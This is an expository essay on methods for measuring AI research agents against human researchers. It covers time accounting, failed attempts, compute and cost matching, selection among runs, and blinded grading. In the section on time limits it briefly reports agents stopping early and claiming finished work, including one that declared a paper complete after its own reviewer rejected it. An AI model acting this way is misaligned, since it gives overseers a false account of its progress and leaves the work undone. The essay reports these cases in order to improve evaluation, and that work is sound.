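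The size of the agent's apparent advantage can therefore depend on when the study's tasks come from. This year's project records may include an analysis repeated in 200 variations only because an agent made it easy. METR calls such work a "Cadillac task". A researcher without AI might need weeks to do it, so the agent would look much faster at something she would never have chosen to do. Tasks from 2021 understate the agent's advantage because they leave out worthwhile work that only became practical with AI. A study could draw some tasks from each period and report the two results separately. Neither result would measure how much AI increases the value of researchers' work, because participants with fixed tasks can't move their time to the work where AI helps most.

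## Measuring how long the work took

A claim that an agent is ten times as fast as a researcher depends on when timing starts, when it stops and which time in between is counted. A study can record at least five different times for the same piece of work.

| Time | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Everything between start and finish, including nights, meals and queues |
| Working time | Hours in which a person actively worked on the task |
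| Agent run time | From the agent's first step to its submission, including waits for its tools |
| Experiment waiting time | Hours in which nobody could proceed until a computation or laboratory procedure ended |
| Oversight time | Working time that people spent setting up, supervising, checking and repairing an agent's work |

Oversight time is the easiest to leave out, because the agent's logs don't record it.

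### One analysis on four clocks

Suppose a laboratory needs an analysis that includes a 10-hour computer experiment. A researcher working alone spends 20 hours working and 10 hours waiting for the experiment. An agent works for only 2 hours, plus the same 10-hour wait. But its supervisor spends 4 hours writing instructions and preparing data, 1 hour watching the run, 7 hours checking the result and 6 hours repairing it, for a total of 18 hours. The table leaves out nights and other breaks.

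| What the clock counts | Researcher alone (hours) | Agent and supervisor (hours) | Apparent speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the research, without the experiment | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| First step to submission, with the experiment | 30 | 12 | 2.5 |
| Human working time | 20 | 18 | 1.1 |
| Receiving the task to having a usable result | 30 | 29 | 1.03 |

The first row comes closest to comparing the agent with the researcher directly, but it stops timing the agent too early, at 2 hours. The agent hadn't finished the job by then, because its submission still needed 6 hours of repairs. A laboratory that is short of staff should care most about human working time, and one with a deadline should care about the last row.

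Checking and setup time need careful accounting too. If a colleague would normally spend 3 hours checking the researcher's analysis, those hours belong in the researcher's total, and the comparison of human working time becomes 23 hours to 18. If the same instructions and data work for ten analyses, the 4 hours of setup come to 0.4 per analysis, and the supervisor's total for each falls to 14.4 hours.

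### Breaks and waiting

A study should compare the agent's time with both the researcher's elapsed time and the hours she worked. A researcher who starts at 9 a.m. on Monday and works eight hours a day without a break will complete 20 hours of work at 1 p.m. on Wednesday, 52 hours after she began. An agent that finishes the same work in 16 hours without stopping is 3.25 times as fast by elapsed time, but only 1.25 times as fast by hours worked. Not needing sleep is an advantage for anyone with a deadline, but it doesn't show that the agent gets more done in an hour.

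Participants can record their working time with a timer, and the study team can check it against activity logs from the participants' computers. Participants should stop the timer for meals, sleep and other jobs, but keep it running while they are thinking or stuck. People also have ideas during breaks, so the recorded time slightly understates human effort.

Time spent waiting for experiments needs its own entry because it affects researchers and agents differently. If a researcher starts a 10-hour experiment at 5 p.m., it ends at 3 a.m. and uses none of her working time. An agent can start the next step at 3 a.m., six hours before she returns to work. During a daytime wait, she might read for this task or work on another project, and only the reading counts as working time on this task.

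### Unfinished work

A study needs a rule for how to count the time spent on attempts that never produce an acceptable result. Suppose four researchers and six agent runs attempt a task with a 10-hour limit. Three researchers finish after 5, 6 and 9 hours, and the fourth is still working when time runs out. Three agent runs succeed after 1, 1 and 2 hours, and the other three fail.

The simplest calculation averages only the successes, which gives 6.7 hours for the researchers and 1.3 for the agent, so the agent looks five times as fast. This leaves out the quarter of the researchers and half of the agent's runs that failed. Counting each failure as the full 10 hours gives 7.5 hours for the researchers and 5.7 for the agent, so the agent looks only 1.3 times as fast.

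Neither calculation gives the average time needed to finish, because the fourth researcher's time is unknown. She might have finished five minutes after the limit, or never. Statisticians call her time censored, meaning that it is known only to be longer than 10 hours.

A completion curve avoids guessing. It shows the share of all attempts that had succeeded by each hour.

| Hours since the start | Researchers finished | Agent runs finished |
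|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 33% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 25% | 50% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 75% | 50% |

The agent is ahead for the first 6 hours, the two are level until hour 9, and the researchers are ahead after that. A single speed ratio would not show this change.

If a study does need one number, it can use the restricted mean time. Let F(t) be the share of attempts that have succeeded by hour t, and let L be the time limit. The restricted mean is the area between the completion curve and 100%, from the start to the limit:

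∫₀ᴸ (1 − F(t)) dt

All of the researchers are unfinished for the first 5 hours, three quarters for the next hour, half for the next 3 hours and a quarter for the last hour, which gives 5 + 0.75 + 1.5 + 0.25 = 7.5 hours. For the agent, the sum is 1 + 0.67 + 4, or about 5.7 hours. These are the same figures as before, so counting failures at the 10-hour limit gives the average time within those 10 hours that the task remained undone.

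The result depends on the time limit. With a 5-hour limit, the restricted means would be 5 hours for the researchers and 3.2 for the agent. With a 20-hour limit and no further successes, they would be 10 and 10.7 hours, so the agent would look slower. The designer therefore needs to fix the limit in advance and publish the whole curve with the average.

The 2024 replication games show how much unfinished work can affect a comparison of times. Among the teams that reproduced their paper's results, AI-led teams took 2.2 times as long on average as human-only teams. Counting each failed team at the full seven hours gives averages of about 331 minutes for AI-led teams and 102 minutes for human-only teams, a ratio of 3.2.

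METR times only successful human attempts, which also affects its time horizons. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

### Fast wrong answers

An agent can fail long before the time limit by submitting a wrong answer. Suppose each of the three failed runs did so after half an hour. If the study averaged the times of all six submissions, the failures would make the agent look faster by lowering its average from 1.3 hours, for the successes alone, to 0.9 hours.

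An analyst can make almost the same error by using a standard medical method for censored data, such as the Kaplan–Meier curve, and marking the three wrong answers as censored at half an hour. The method then assumes that those runs would have gone on to succeed at the same rate as the others. The curve reaches 100% after 2 hours and the restricted mean is 1.3 hours, as if the failures had never happened. But a run that has ended with a wrong answer will never succeed, so the analyst should keep it in the calculation as unfinished until the limit.

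The same applies to a researcher who quits because she is stuck. If she instead leaves at hour 3 because her child is ill, censoring her time at that point is reasonable, since her reason for leaving is unrelated to how hard she found the task.

A completion is the first submission that meets a standard set before the study began. Graders may need weeks to decide which submissions meet it, so the study team should save every submission with a timestamp and work out the completion times after grading. If participants may correct and resubmit their work, the clock keeps running until they submit a version that passes. An agent that stops early with budget left gets no credit for speed unless its work meets the standard.

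### Parallel runs

A laboratory can run several agents at once, so the total amount of agent work can exceed the elapsed time. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures how long agents ran, not how much time they saved, since three days of agent work might replace a week of a researcher's time or just an hour.

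If the laboratory starts all six runs from the example together, the first correct answer arrives after 1 hour. If an automatic test can recognise a correct answer, the laboratory has its result at that point. Otherwise, a person has to check the submissions, and the three wrong answers arrive first, after half an hour. If she checks submissions in the order they arrive and each takes an hour, she rejects the third wrong answer at 3.5 hours and approves a correct one at 4.5 hours, after 4 hours of checking.

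The fastest of the six agent runs should be compared with the fastest of the four researchers, who finished in 5 hours, rather than with the researchers' average. Even then, six attempts are more likely than four to include a very fast one. A study of parallel work should therefore use the same number of attempts on each side, or report how elapsed time changes with the number of attempts. In either case, it should also report the total hours.

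### Remembered and estimated human time

Timing researchers is expensive, so many comparisons rely on someone's estimate of how long the work would have taken. METR's 2025 trial with software developers is good evidence against trusting such estimates. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

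The 19% slowdown is weak evidence about current agents, because the developers used models from early 2025. Their misjudgment is still relevant, since an estimated human baseline depends on the same kind of judgment. The developers had just done the work, on their own projects, and had reported how long each task took, yet they got the direction of the effect wrong. They misjudged how the time would have differed under the other condition.

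Thareja, Ruth and colleagues (2026) relied on memory in this way in *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed*. They used Claude to reproduce published experiments on FABRIC, a shared network of research computers, and compared the hours they spent with how long they thought the work would have taken by hand.

| Field | Hours with AI | Estimated hours by hand | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
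| Computer networking | 12 | 70 | 5.8 |
| Molecular dynamics | 6 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Genomics | 10 | 60 | 6.0 |

The hours with AI sensibly count the researchers' own time, including reviewing code, fixing errors and prompting the agent again. The same researchers estimated the hours by hand from memory of similar past work. Thareja and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the estimates. They say that the fourfold to sixfold figure is not a measured speedup and that a defensible number would need independent people to reproduce the experiments.

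The researchers' memories would have to be very wrong for AI to have saved them no time. Developers in METR's study felt that a task had taken 80 minutes when it had taken 119, an error of about 1.5 times. If the researchers overestimated the time for manual work by the same factor, AI still made the work roughly three to four times faster. Their estimates are therefore reasonable evidence that AI saved them time, but poor evidence of how much.

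Part of the work also remained unfinished. For one of the four networking papers, the team did not finish testing two newer versions of the protocol. In the genomics case, data for one of five bacterial strains was missing from the public repository. If the 70 and 60 hours were estimates for complete reproductions, the ratios compare finished work with partly finished work.

### Processing time and calendar time

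Another error is to compare a machine's processing time with a human project's calendar time. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux et al., 2025) describes a system that ran three psychology studies, from hypothesis to manuscript, in an average of 17 hours of processing time each. If a human team took three weeks, or 504 hours, to complete such a study, the system would seem about 30 times as fast. But if a researcher spent 60 working hours on the project during those weeks, the ratio would fall to about 3.5.

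People also did work that the 17 hours do not include. The system received experimental tasks that other researchers had already validated, in a form ready to run online. The experiment needed approval from an ethics committee. The team checked the settings and launched the experiment by hand, and two experimenters monitored messages from participants while it ran. The weeks counted for a human team would normally include preparing the tasks and applying for approval.

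The average also covers three studies, of which only the first collected data, from 288 participants. The other two reanalysed that data. The system had calculated that the third study needed 566 participants, so a team that kept to that sample size would have had to recruit more people. A fair test would give human researchers the same prepared tasks, the same approval and, for the later studies, the same data, then log their working time until they had a manuscript.

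### Task lengths that nobody timed

The task lengths in OpenAI's reports on its own agents are also estimates of how long a person would need, not measurements of how long anyone took. According to EconoTimes, the November 2026 report found that agents' success rate without human help doubled between March and October on two-to-four-hour tasks and rose from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

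The bands are not the agents' run times either, though they are easy to misread that way. Fortune (2026) said results from OpenAI's September report were about tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours". An agent may have finished some of those tasks in 20 minutes and others in a day. Someone who reads the bands as run times could conclude that agents are as slow as people, but the figures don't compare their speeds.

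If the estimates were twice the true human times, the two-to-four-hour band would contain tasks that take people one to two hours. The improvement since March would be less affected, because the same error would apply in both months. But OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. If they now pick more suitable jobs in each band, success rates could rise even if the agents haven't improved.

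Language models can also estimate how long work would take people. Epoch AI asked them how long each change to OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Across 41 core contributors, 8% of the days on which they contributed in the second quarter of 2026 included work estimated at more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. No engineer could do that much unaided in a day, so this is consistent with AI speeding people up. Epoch AI treats the estimates as at most an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

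Estimates of human time are most common for long tasks, where paying people to do the work costs the most. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's longest tasks more often have "guesstimated" human times than measured ones. This is one reason to treat the time horizons of strong models as rough. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

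Such intervals don't account for every error in the human times. METR's original analysis treats each human time as exact, and ErnestScribbler calculated that allowing for uncertainty in those times widens the intervals by 14%. A systematic error would matter much more. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be about 5 or 28 hours.

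The estimated pace of improvement is more reliable. The doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks.

Some studies will still have to rely on estimates of how long a human would take. They can at least collect these before the agent attempts the task, from people who won't be running the agent. Each estimator should give a range and say what it includes, such as time spent waiting or learning the software. The report should call the result an estimated time saving, since "speedup" suggests that somebody timed both the human and the agent.

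### One paper attempted by both sides

Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*, recorded human hours. Their system, running on GPT-5.2, tried to reproduce three tables and a figure from a 1996 sociology paper about which kinds of music people dislike. It had the paper and the survey data but not the original code. The system wrote code, compared the output with the published results, scored the match out of 100, and revised the code until the score was at least 95 or it had made 100 attempts.

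A graduate student and an undergraduate, both co-authors on the study, independently reproduced the same results and wrote all their code by hand. Together they spent about 45 hours. The system's run time comes to about 9.4 hours if it worked on the four targets one after another, calculated by multiplying the number of attempts by their average length.

| Target | Attempts | Average minutes per attempt | Best score |
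|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1 | 100 | 1.9 | 74 |
| Table 2 | 100 | 2.2 | 63 |
| Table 3 | 100 | 1.0 | 85 |
| Figure 1 | 24 | 1.9 | 95 |

Dividing 45 by 9.4 makes the system look 4.8 times as fast, but the 45 hours are the combined working time of two people. If they shared the work equally and worked at the same time, they took 22.5 hours, and the ratio is 2.4. They also reported that splitting the work slowed them down, because they had used different variable names and software libraries. The system's 9.4 hours exclude the time that people spent building the system, writing a separate program for each target and cutting the survey down to the relevant variables.

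More seriously, the system and the students had no shared standard for when the work was finished. The system met its own standard of 95 only on the figure, so its run time on the tables shows how long it took to use up its attempts. Kubota and colleagues judge that it did about as well as the students overall, and better on some targets. In the original paper, people with higher racism scores were more likely to dislike music associated with minority groups. The system recovered almost exactly the published strength of that link (0.132, compared with 0.130), while the students found almost no link (0.021). The students' version of Table 3 covered only 449 respondents, compared with about 1,600 in the original, but they came closer than the system on several values in Table 1.

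On this paper, the system produced a rough reproduction about as good as two students' work, and its run time was much shorter than their working time. A comparison based on one paper and one pair of students can't show how much faster such a system usually is, or how it would compare with specialists or with researchers using AI.

The system reached its best score on Table 1 at attempt 18, roughly 34 minutes in, and then ran for another 2.6 hours without improving. The 45 hours would have been much more informative if the students had saved dated versions of their tables as they worked. Kubota and colleagues could then have scored those versions in the same way and found when each side first reached a score of 60, 70 or 80.

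## Time limits, compute and cost

A study that stops both sides after eight hours measures the quality of their work only at hour eight. If the designer also scores versions from other times, such as hour two and hour thirty, they can plot each side's score against time.

A single time limit can be misleading even when comparing two agents. *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific codebases, recorded when agents solved tasks during one-hour attempts. After ten minutes, OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks and Anthropic's Fable 25.9%, but Fable overtook Astra at about 31 minutes.

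A short time limit can also hide what an agent can do. *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write training tasks for other models, raised one agent's limit from 45 to 180 minutes, and the agent's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. The extra time let the agent test its draft tasks on the other model and adjust their difficulty, which it couldn't judge by reasoning alone.

METR's July 2026 post on agents' spending cites two earlier studies comparing agents with people. In *RE-Bench* (2024), agents did better than people on machine-learning engineering problems at small budgets and worse at large ones. In *PaperBench* (2025), agents led early at rebuilding published machine-learning research from scratch, but people later overtook them. Cunningham (2026) suggests in *Expenditure on Agents* that this happens because agents tend either to do a task more cheaply than people or to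 fail at any price, so a little money solves many problems and further spending achieves little.

METR compares an agent that can do only the easier parts of a task to an apple picker who can reach only the low branches. The picker soon runs out of fruit, and running the agent a second time doesn't help because it attempts the same parts again.

Newer agents seem to keep improving for longer. Garikaparthi and colleagues' agent, running on GPT-5, typically stopped improving after about nine hours. Jaffe and Sherburn report that in TasteVal, 21% of GPT-5's runs improved after 30 hours of computing, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. A study that bases its limit on when older agents stopped improving could therefore underestimate current ones.

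More time can also make the result worse. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes a task in which agents estimated redshift, which astronomers use to calculate distances. Perfect predictions scored 1, and predictions worse than always guessing the average scored below 0. When agents had no extra information about the task, more time lowered their mean score from −0.43 to −0.71, apparently because they went further with a wrong approach. When they knew more about the task's interface, more time raised it from −0.61 to −0.38.

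### Fixed limits, several limits and no limit

A fixed limit is simple to run and easy to explain to participants. Its main weakness is that it affects some tasks more than others. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that tasks which take skilled people longer also require agents to use more compute, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. If a study gives every task the same four hours, its result will mostly reflect performance on the shorter ones.

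Using several time limits shows more of how performance changes with time. Setting one long limit and scoring the versions saved along the way, as *ScienceIDE* did, takes fewer runs than testing each limit separately. But *ScienceIDE* warns that these scores may differ from what agents would achieve if given a shorter limit from the start. The same is true of people. A researcher with 32 hours may spend the first four reading and have nothing to show at hour two, while one with only two hours will write a quick first version immediately.

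PaperBench gave its human participants up to four weeks, which may have exaggerated the agent's early lead. The participants' scores rose slowly in the first hours, perhaps because they were still reading the paper they had to replicate. They might have started coding sooner under a three-hour limit.

Testing each limit separately avoids this problem but requires different people for each limit, because anyone repeating a task would remember it. Five researchers at each of three limits means 15 researchers per task. A reasonable compromise is to give most participants the long limit, save their work at regular intervals, and give a few others a short limit to see how much the saved versions understate what people can do when they plan for less time.

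Letting participants work until they think they have finished is closest to normal research. It also tests how well they judge when to stop, which agents have often judged badly. Most of the models tested in *PaperBench* frequently quit early, reporting that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. *PaperBench* then tested a scaffold that prevented agents from stopping early and prompted them to work in small steps. With it, the score of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, overtaking Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, which fell from 21.0% to 16.1%.

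Agents were still stopping too early in 2026. One agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. They also note that another benchmark's developers, who built PostTrainBench, had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

A study can set a long time limit and ask each participant, human or AI, to mark the point at which they would have handed in the work, then carry on. The marked versions show what happens when participants decide for themselves when to stop, and the final versions show what they can do with the full time. People may lose interest after marking their work as finished, so the study should pay them for the extra hours.

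### TasteVal's two multipliers

A study with two full curves still needs a way to summarise the difference between them. Jaffe and Sherburn do this in two ways, by comparing the compute needed to reach the same score and by comparing final scores.

The compute multiplier starts from two curves of score against GPU hours, where one GPU hour is an hour's use of one processor. Both end at 40 hours, but usually at different scores. Let s* be the lower of the two final scores. The side that finished lower counts as having used all 40 hours to reach s*, and the other side counts only the hours it had used when it first reached that score. Then:

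compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours to reach s* ÷ model's GPU hours to reach s*

Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1.0, and the model reaches 1.0 at hour 20 and finishes at 1.5. The multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If the model instead finishes at 0.8, a score the expert reached at hour 10, the multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25.

Counting the whole budget for the lower side can give the model a multiplier above 1 even when the expert reached the score first. Suppose the expert reached 1.0 at hour 15 and never improved on it, while the model reached 1.0 at hour 20 and kept improving. The multiplier is still 2. This is defensible because the expert had another 25 hours and couldn't improve the score, but it doesn't mean the model was ahead throughout.

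The performance multiplier ignores the hours and compares final scores. For each run, Jaffe and Sherburn rescale the final score y so that a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert attempt gets 1:

s = (y − y_weak) ÷ (y_expert − y_weak)

If the weak solution has an error of 4.0, the expert 3.0 and the model 2.5, then s = (2.5 − 4.0) ÷ (3.0 − 4.0) = 1.5. They average a model's runs on each task, counting negative scores as 0, and call this average v. If no run on a task beats the weak solution, they set v to 0.01. For T tasks, the model's performance multiplier is the geometric mean:

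(v₁ × v₂ × … × v_T)^(1/T)

The compute multiplier also uses a geometric mean, so a model that is four times as efficient on one task and a quarter as efficient on another gets a multiplier of 1. An ordinary average would give 2.1.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and a performance multiplier of 1.14 (1.01 to 1.31). The interval for the compute multiplier is wide mainly because there were only eight tasks and the multipliers often varied enormously between them. The compute multiplier doesn't depend much on the 40-hour limit. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut the curves off earlier, it stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 at every limit from 10 hours up.

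The two multipliers can differ greatly because progress slows towards the end of an attempt. Suppose an expert scores 98 at hour 20 and 100 at hour 40. A model that finishes with 98 at hour 40 has a compute multiplier of 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. A second model that reaches 100 at hour 20 and finishes with 102 has a multiplier of 40 ÷ 20 = 2. The models' final scores differ by about 4%, but their compute multipliers differ by a factor of four.

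The same reasoning helps explain why the compute multiplier has recently doubled every 3 months but the performance multiplier only every 14.6 months. If the score grows in proportion to hᵃ, where h is hours of computing, then a model c times as efficient as the expert has a final score cᵃ times as high. Opus 5.5's two figures fit a value of about 0.16 for a. With that value, doubling a model's efficiency raises its final score by only about 12%. Efficiency that doubles every 3 months would therefore double final scores about every 19 months, which is within the measured interval of 8.4 to 29.8 months.

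This simple curve doesn't explain everything. The compute trend sped up in December 2025, so the performance trend should have sped up too. Jaffe and Sherburn found no significant change in it, though eight tasks may be too few to detect one.

A designer can use the same method to compare people's working hours. In a pilot reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants one of two AI models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Claude Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

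### The expenditure horizon

METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a human would improve the same starting solution equally. This is where their curves of improvement against spending cross. Calculating it requires the agent's curve and an estimate of what human improvements cost.

METR estimated the human labor cost of cutting the NanoGPT speedrun's training time by 1%. Two leading contributors said they had spent 142 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind each record from its code. These estimates were lower than the contributors' own, but after a correction they came to about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

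The true cost may be much higher, because one contributor also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the six records. METR also left out computing costs, but these matter less because each contributor spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 across all their records.

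METR ran six models from the March 2026 record, spending up to $10,000 on each over five days. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because the agents had 32 processors available the whole time.

METR then retested the improvements, running each solution at least 40 times. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be chance variation in training times, which left both with a horizon of $0. The other four models had made real improvements, with horizons from $600 to $3,300.

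The most successful model, Claude Opus 4.8, cut training time by about 1.5%. People could achieve the same reduction for about $3,750, so the agent's horizon could not have been higher than that even if the agent had cost nothing. A cheaper setup would therefore have made little difference. The contest's maintainer judged only about 60% of the speedup good enough to adopt, which would lower the maximum to $2,250.

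METR also calculated the horizons under other assumptions about the cost of human work.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If human work costs $1,000 per 1% instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon falls by 96% and GPT-5.5 moves ahead of it. The $14,400 figure is more than METR budgeted for any run, so it seems to rest on the assumption that the agent would have gained nothing from further spending. Horizons are useful for comparing models tested in the same way, but their dollar values are too uncertain to guide a laboratory's budget.

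A laboratory can also use both an agent and people on the same job. METR suggests spending on the agent until another dollar would achieve more if spent on a person, then switching. Suppose an agent achieves a 1% improvement for $500 and almost nothing after that. If people need $2,500 for the same improvement, the laboratory saves $2,000 by using the agent first. The agent's horizon would be about $2,500, so the horizon doesn't measure the money saved.

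The horizon is undefined if the curves never cross. On four TasteVal tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against total spending, and Opus 5.5 consistently outperformed the experts at lower cost. People might overtake it at some larger budget, but the data don't clearly show this. In such cases, METR suggests reporting what each side pays for a given improvement, such as dollars per 1%.

METR's horizons from July are also out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported that METR had not tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, partly because the model performed strongly on a limited-budget version of the speedrun.

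### Matching on time, computing or money

Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models and the experts equal computing for experiments, but their time and costs still differed. The median model run lasted 48 hours, while the median expert worked for 67. An average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including processors at $2.50 an hour. An average expert attempt cost $9,123, including a salary of $119 an hour, or as much as about 32 runs of Opus 5.5. The $282 spent on one run would hire an expert for just over two hours, with nothing left for experiments.

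Opus 5.5 was ahead with equal compute, so matching on money would only increase its lead. For Claude Opus 4.8, the winner depends on whether the study matches compute or money. Its compute multiplier was 0.84, which means the experts needed about 34 GPU hours to reach the scores it reached in 40. The experts were slightly ahead on this measure, though the interval (0.45 to 1.78) is too wide to be sure. Opus 4.8 wins easily on money, because each run cost only about $290 and its final scores were on average about as good as the experts'.

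The winner can change again if experiments are expensive. Suppose each experiment needed 1,000 processors instead of one, and everything else stayed the same. Opus 4.8's 40 hours of experiments would cost $100,000 in computing, plus $190 for the AI models, for a total of about $100,200. An expert would need 33.6 hours to reach the same score, costing $84,000 in computing and about $7,600 for their time and the coding agent, for a total of about $91,600. The expert would be cheaper because choosing better experiments saves more on computing than the model saves on salary.

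METR recommends matching on money, including the cost of experiments, because a laboratory has to choose between spending on people and spending on agents. This is usually best for funding decisions. Matching on compute is better for comparing how well people and agents design experiments, and matching on elapsed time suits a laboratory with a deadline. A study should record all three, along with wages and prices, so that readers can redo the comparison when prices change.

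Costs are also easy to get wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that a set of software tasks with a published cost of $489.29 actually cost $41.76. The difference came from prompt caching, a discount that providers give for text the model has recently processed. In TasteVal's preliminary experiments, a small change that made better use of caching cut the cost of running the model under test to about a fifth without changing its measured performance. If the study reports only a dollar total, readers can't tell whether an expensive agent was inefficient or the researchers overpaid to run it.

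A small budget for agents can also leave it unclear whether they could match humans. In *Buildrix* (2026), a benchmark for building engineering, engineers averaged 84 points and agents averaged 78, at an average cost of $0.58 per agent run. The result doesn't show whether agents would catch up if the study spent as much on them as on the engineers.

### Serial and parallel work

Forty GPU hours can mean one GPU for 40 hours or 20 GPUs for two hours. If each experiment takes two hours on one GPU, both allow 20 experiments. A researcher with one GPU can learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, but if she runs all 20 at once, she has to choose them before seeing any results.

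TasteVal measures serial work, because participants had one processor and ran one experiment at a time. A compute multiplier of 2 therefore means reaching the same score in half the time on the same hardware, but not necessarily in the same time on half the hardware. A model that learns a lot from each result may have less of an advantage when it has to plan many experiments at once.

In METR's speedrun study, the agents could run many experiments in parallel, while the two human contributors mostly used one processor, mainly to save money. One contributor said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". But the agents and people still explored in different ways, which a comparison of total spending doesn't show. A study should match both the number of processors available at once and the total hours, unless it is testing whether agents make better use of a large cluster.

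The designer also has to choose between one long run and several short ones. AutoDataBench's agent scored 0.541 in 180 minutes, while its 45-minute runs averaged 0.184. Four of those short runs would fit in 180 minutes, but the best of them would have to score almost three times the average to match the long run. Short runs are more useful when a bad early decision can ruin an attempt, because each run starts from scratch.

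### Choosing among many runs

Running an agent 32 times improves the result only if somebody can tell which run did best. Suppose the true quality of an agent's runs follows a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The laboratory picks the run that scores highest on some check, and r is the correlation between that score and true quality. The expected quality of the chosen run is 60 + 10 × r × e, where e is the expected number of standard deviations between the mean and the best of 32 runs.

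| Number of runs | Useless check (r = 0) | Fair check (r = 0.5) | Perfect check (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 6 | 60 | 66 | 73 |
| 32 | 60 | 70 | 81 |

If an expert scores 75 for the same money as 32 agent runs, the agent beats the expert with a perfect check but loses with one that is only fair. With a useless check, the extra 31 runs don't improve the agent's score.

To test how much repeated runs help, Jaffe and Sherburn took up to three runs, kept the one with the best validation score, and reported its test score. TasteVal's validation scores are a valid way to choose a run because the final result comes from separate test data. Picking the run with the best test score would have inflated the result. Jaffe and Sherburn also correctly counted the cost of every run, including those they discarded.

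For open-ended research, a person may check each run by reading its paper. If that takes two hours at $119 an hour, the cost of a $282 run rises to $520, and the $9,123 for one expert attempt pays for 17 runs instead of 32. A designer who uses an AI model to choose among runs should first measure, on practice tasks, how well its choices agree with the graders'.

The same rule should apply to people. PaperBench recruited three people to attempt each of four papers, scored their work after a week, and let only the best of the three continue. It then compared the selected attempts with o1's average over three runs. People may still have overtaken o1 without this selection, since o1 barely improved after the first hour, but the size of their lead depends partly on it. TasteVal also favors people, because it compares the best expert attempt on each task with a model's average. That makes Opus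 5.5's win more convincing, but a model that narrowly loses may still be better than a typical expert.

Differences between best results can partly reflect how many attempts were made and how long each ran. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, published by a company that sells computing power, reports the best results from 153 runs by 18 models on a related contest. Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record in 8.7 days, and Opus 5 closed 53.6% in 2.9 days. After 24 hours, they had closed about 41% and 35%, so much of the final difference may come from the extra days. Before it starts, a study should fix the number of attempts, their length and the rule for choosing among them. It should report the average attempt alongside the chosen one.

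## Hiding from graders who did the work

A grader who knows an agent wrote a report may score it lower or higher for that reason alone. Suppose an agent's report deserves 62 out of 100 and a researcher's deserves 60. If graders take five points off anything they believe a machine wrote, the researcher wins 60 to 57. Blinding keeps graders from knowing who did the work. It matters most when scores depend on judgment. A program that measures training time, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, gives the same score whoever wrote the code.

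### Labels can push scores either way

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, measured the effect of authorship labels directly. They took 30 passages in which the French writer Raymond Queneau told one story in different styles, and paired each with GPT-4's attempt at the same style. They asked 556 people and 13 AI models which passage matched the style better. Some saw no labels, some correct labels, and some swapped labels.

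| Labels shown | People who chose the AI passage | AI models' choices of the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The passages never changed, so the labels alone moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3, both towards work labelled as human. Judging literary style is very different from judging research, though, and the effect could be smaller for research.

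Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, took 150 papers submitted to the ICLR conference and changed only the statement of how the authors had used AI. All six AI graders gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything than when it said the authors had used none. Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that tests whether such a statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating.

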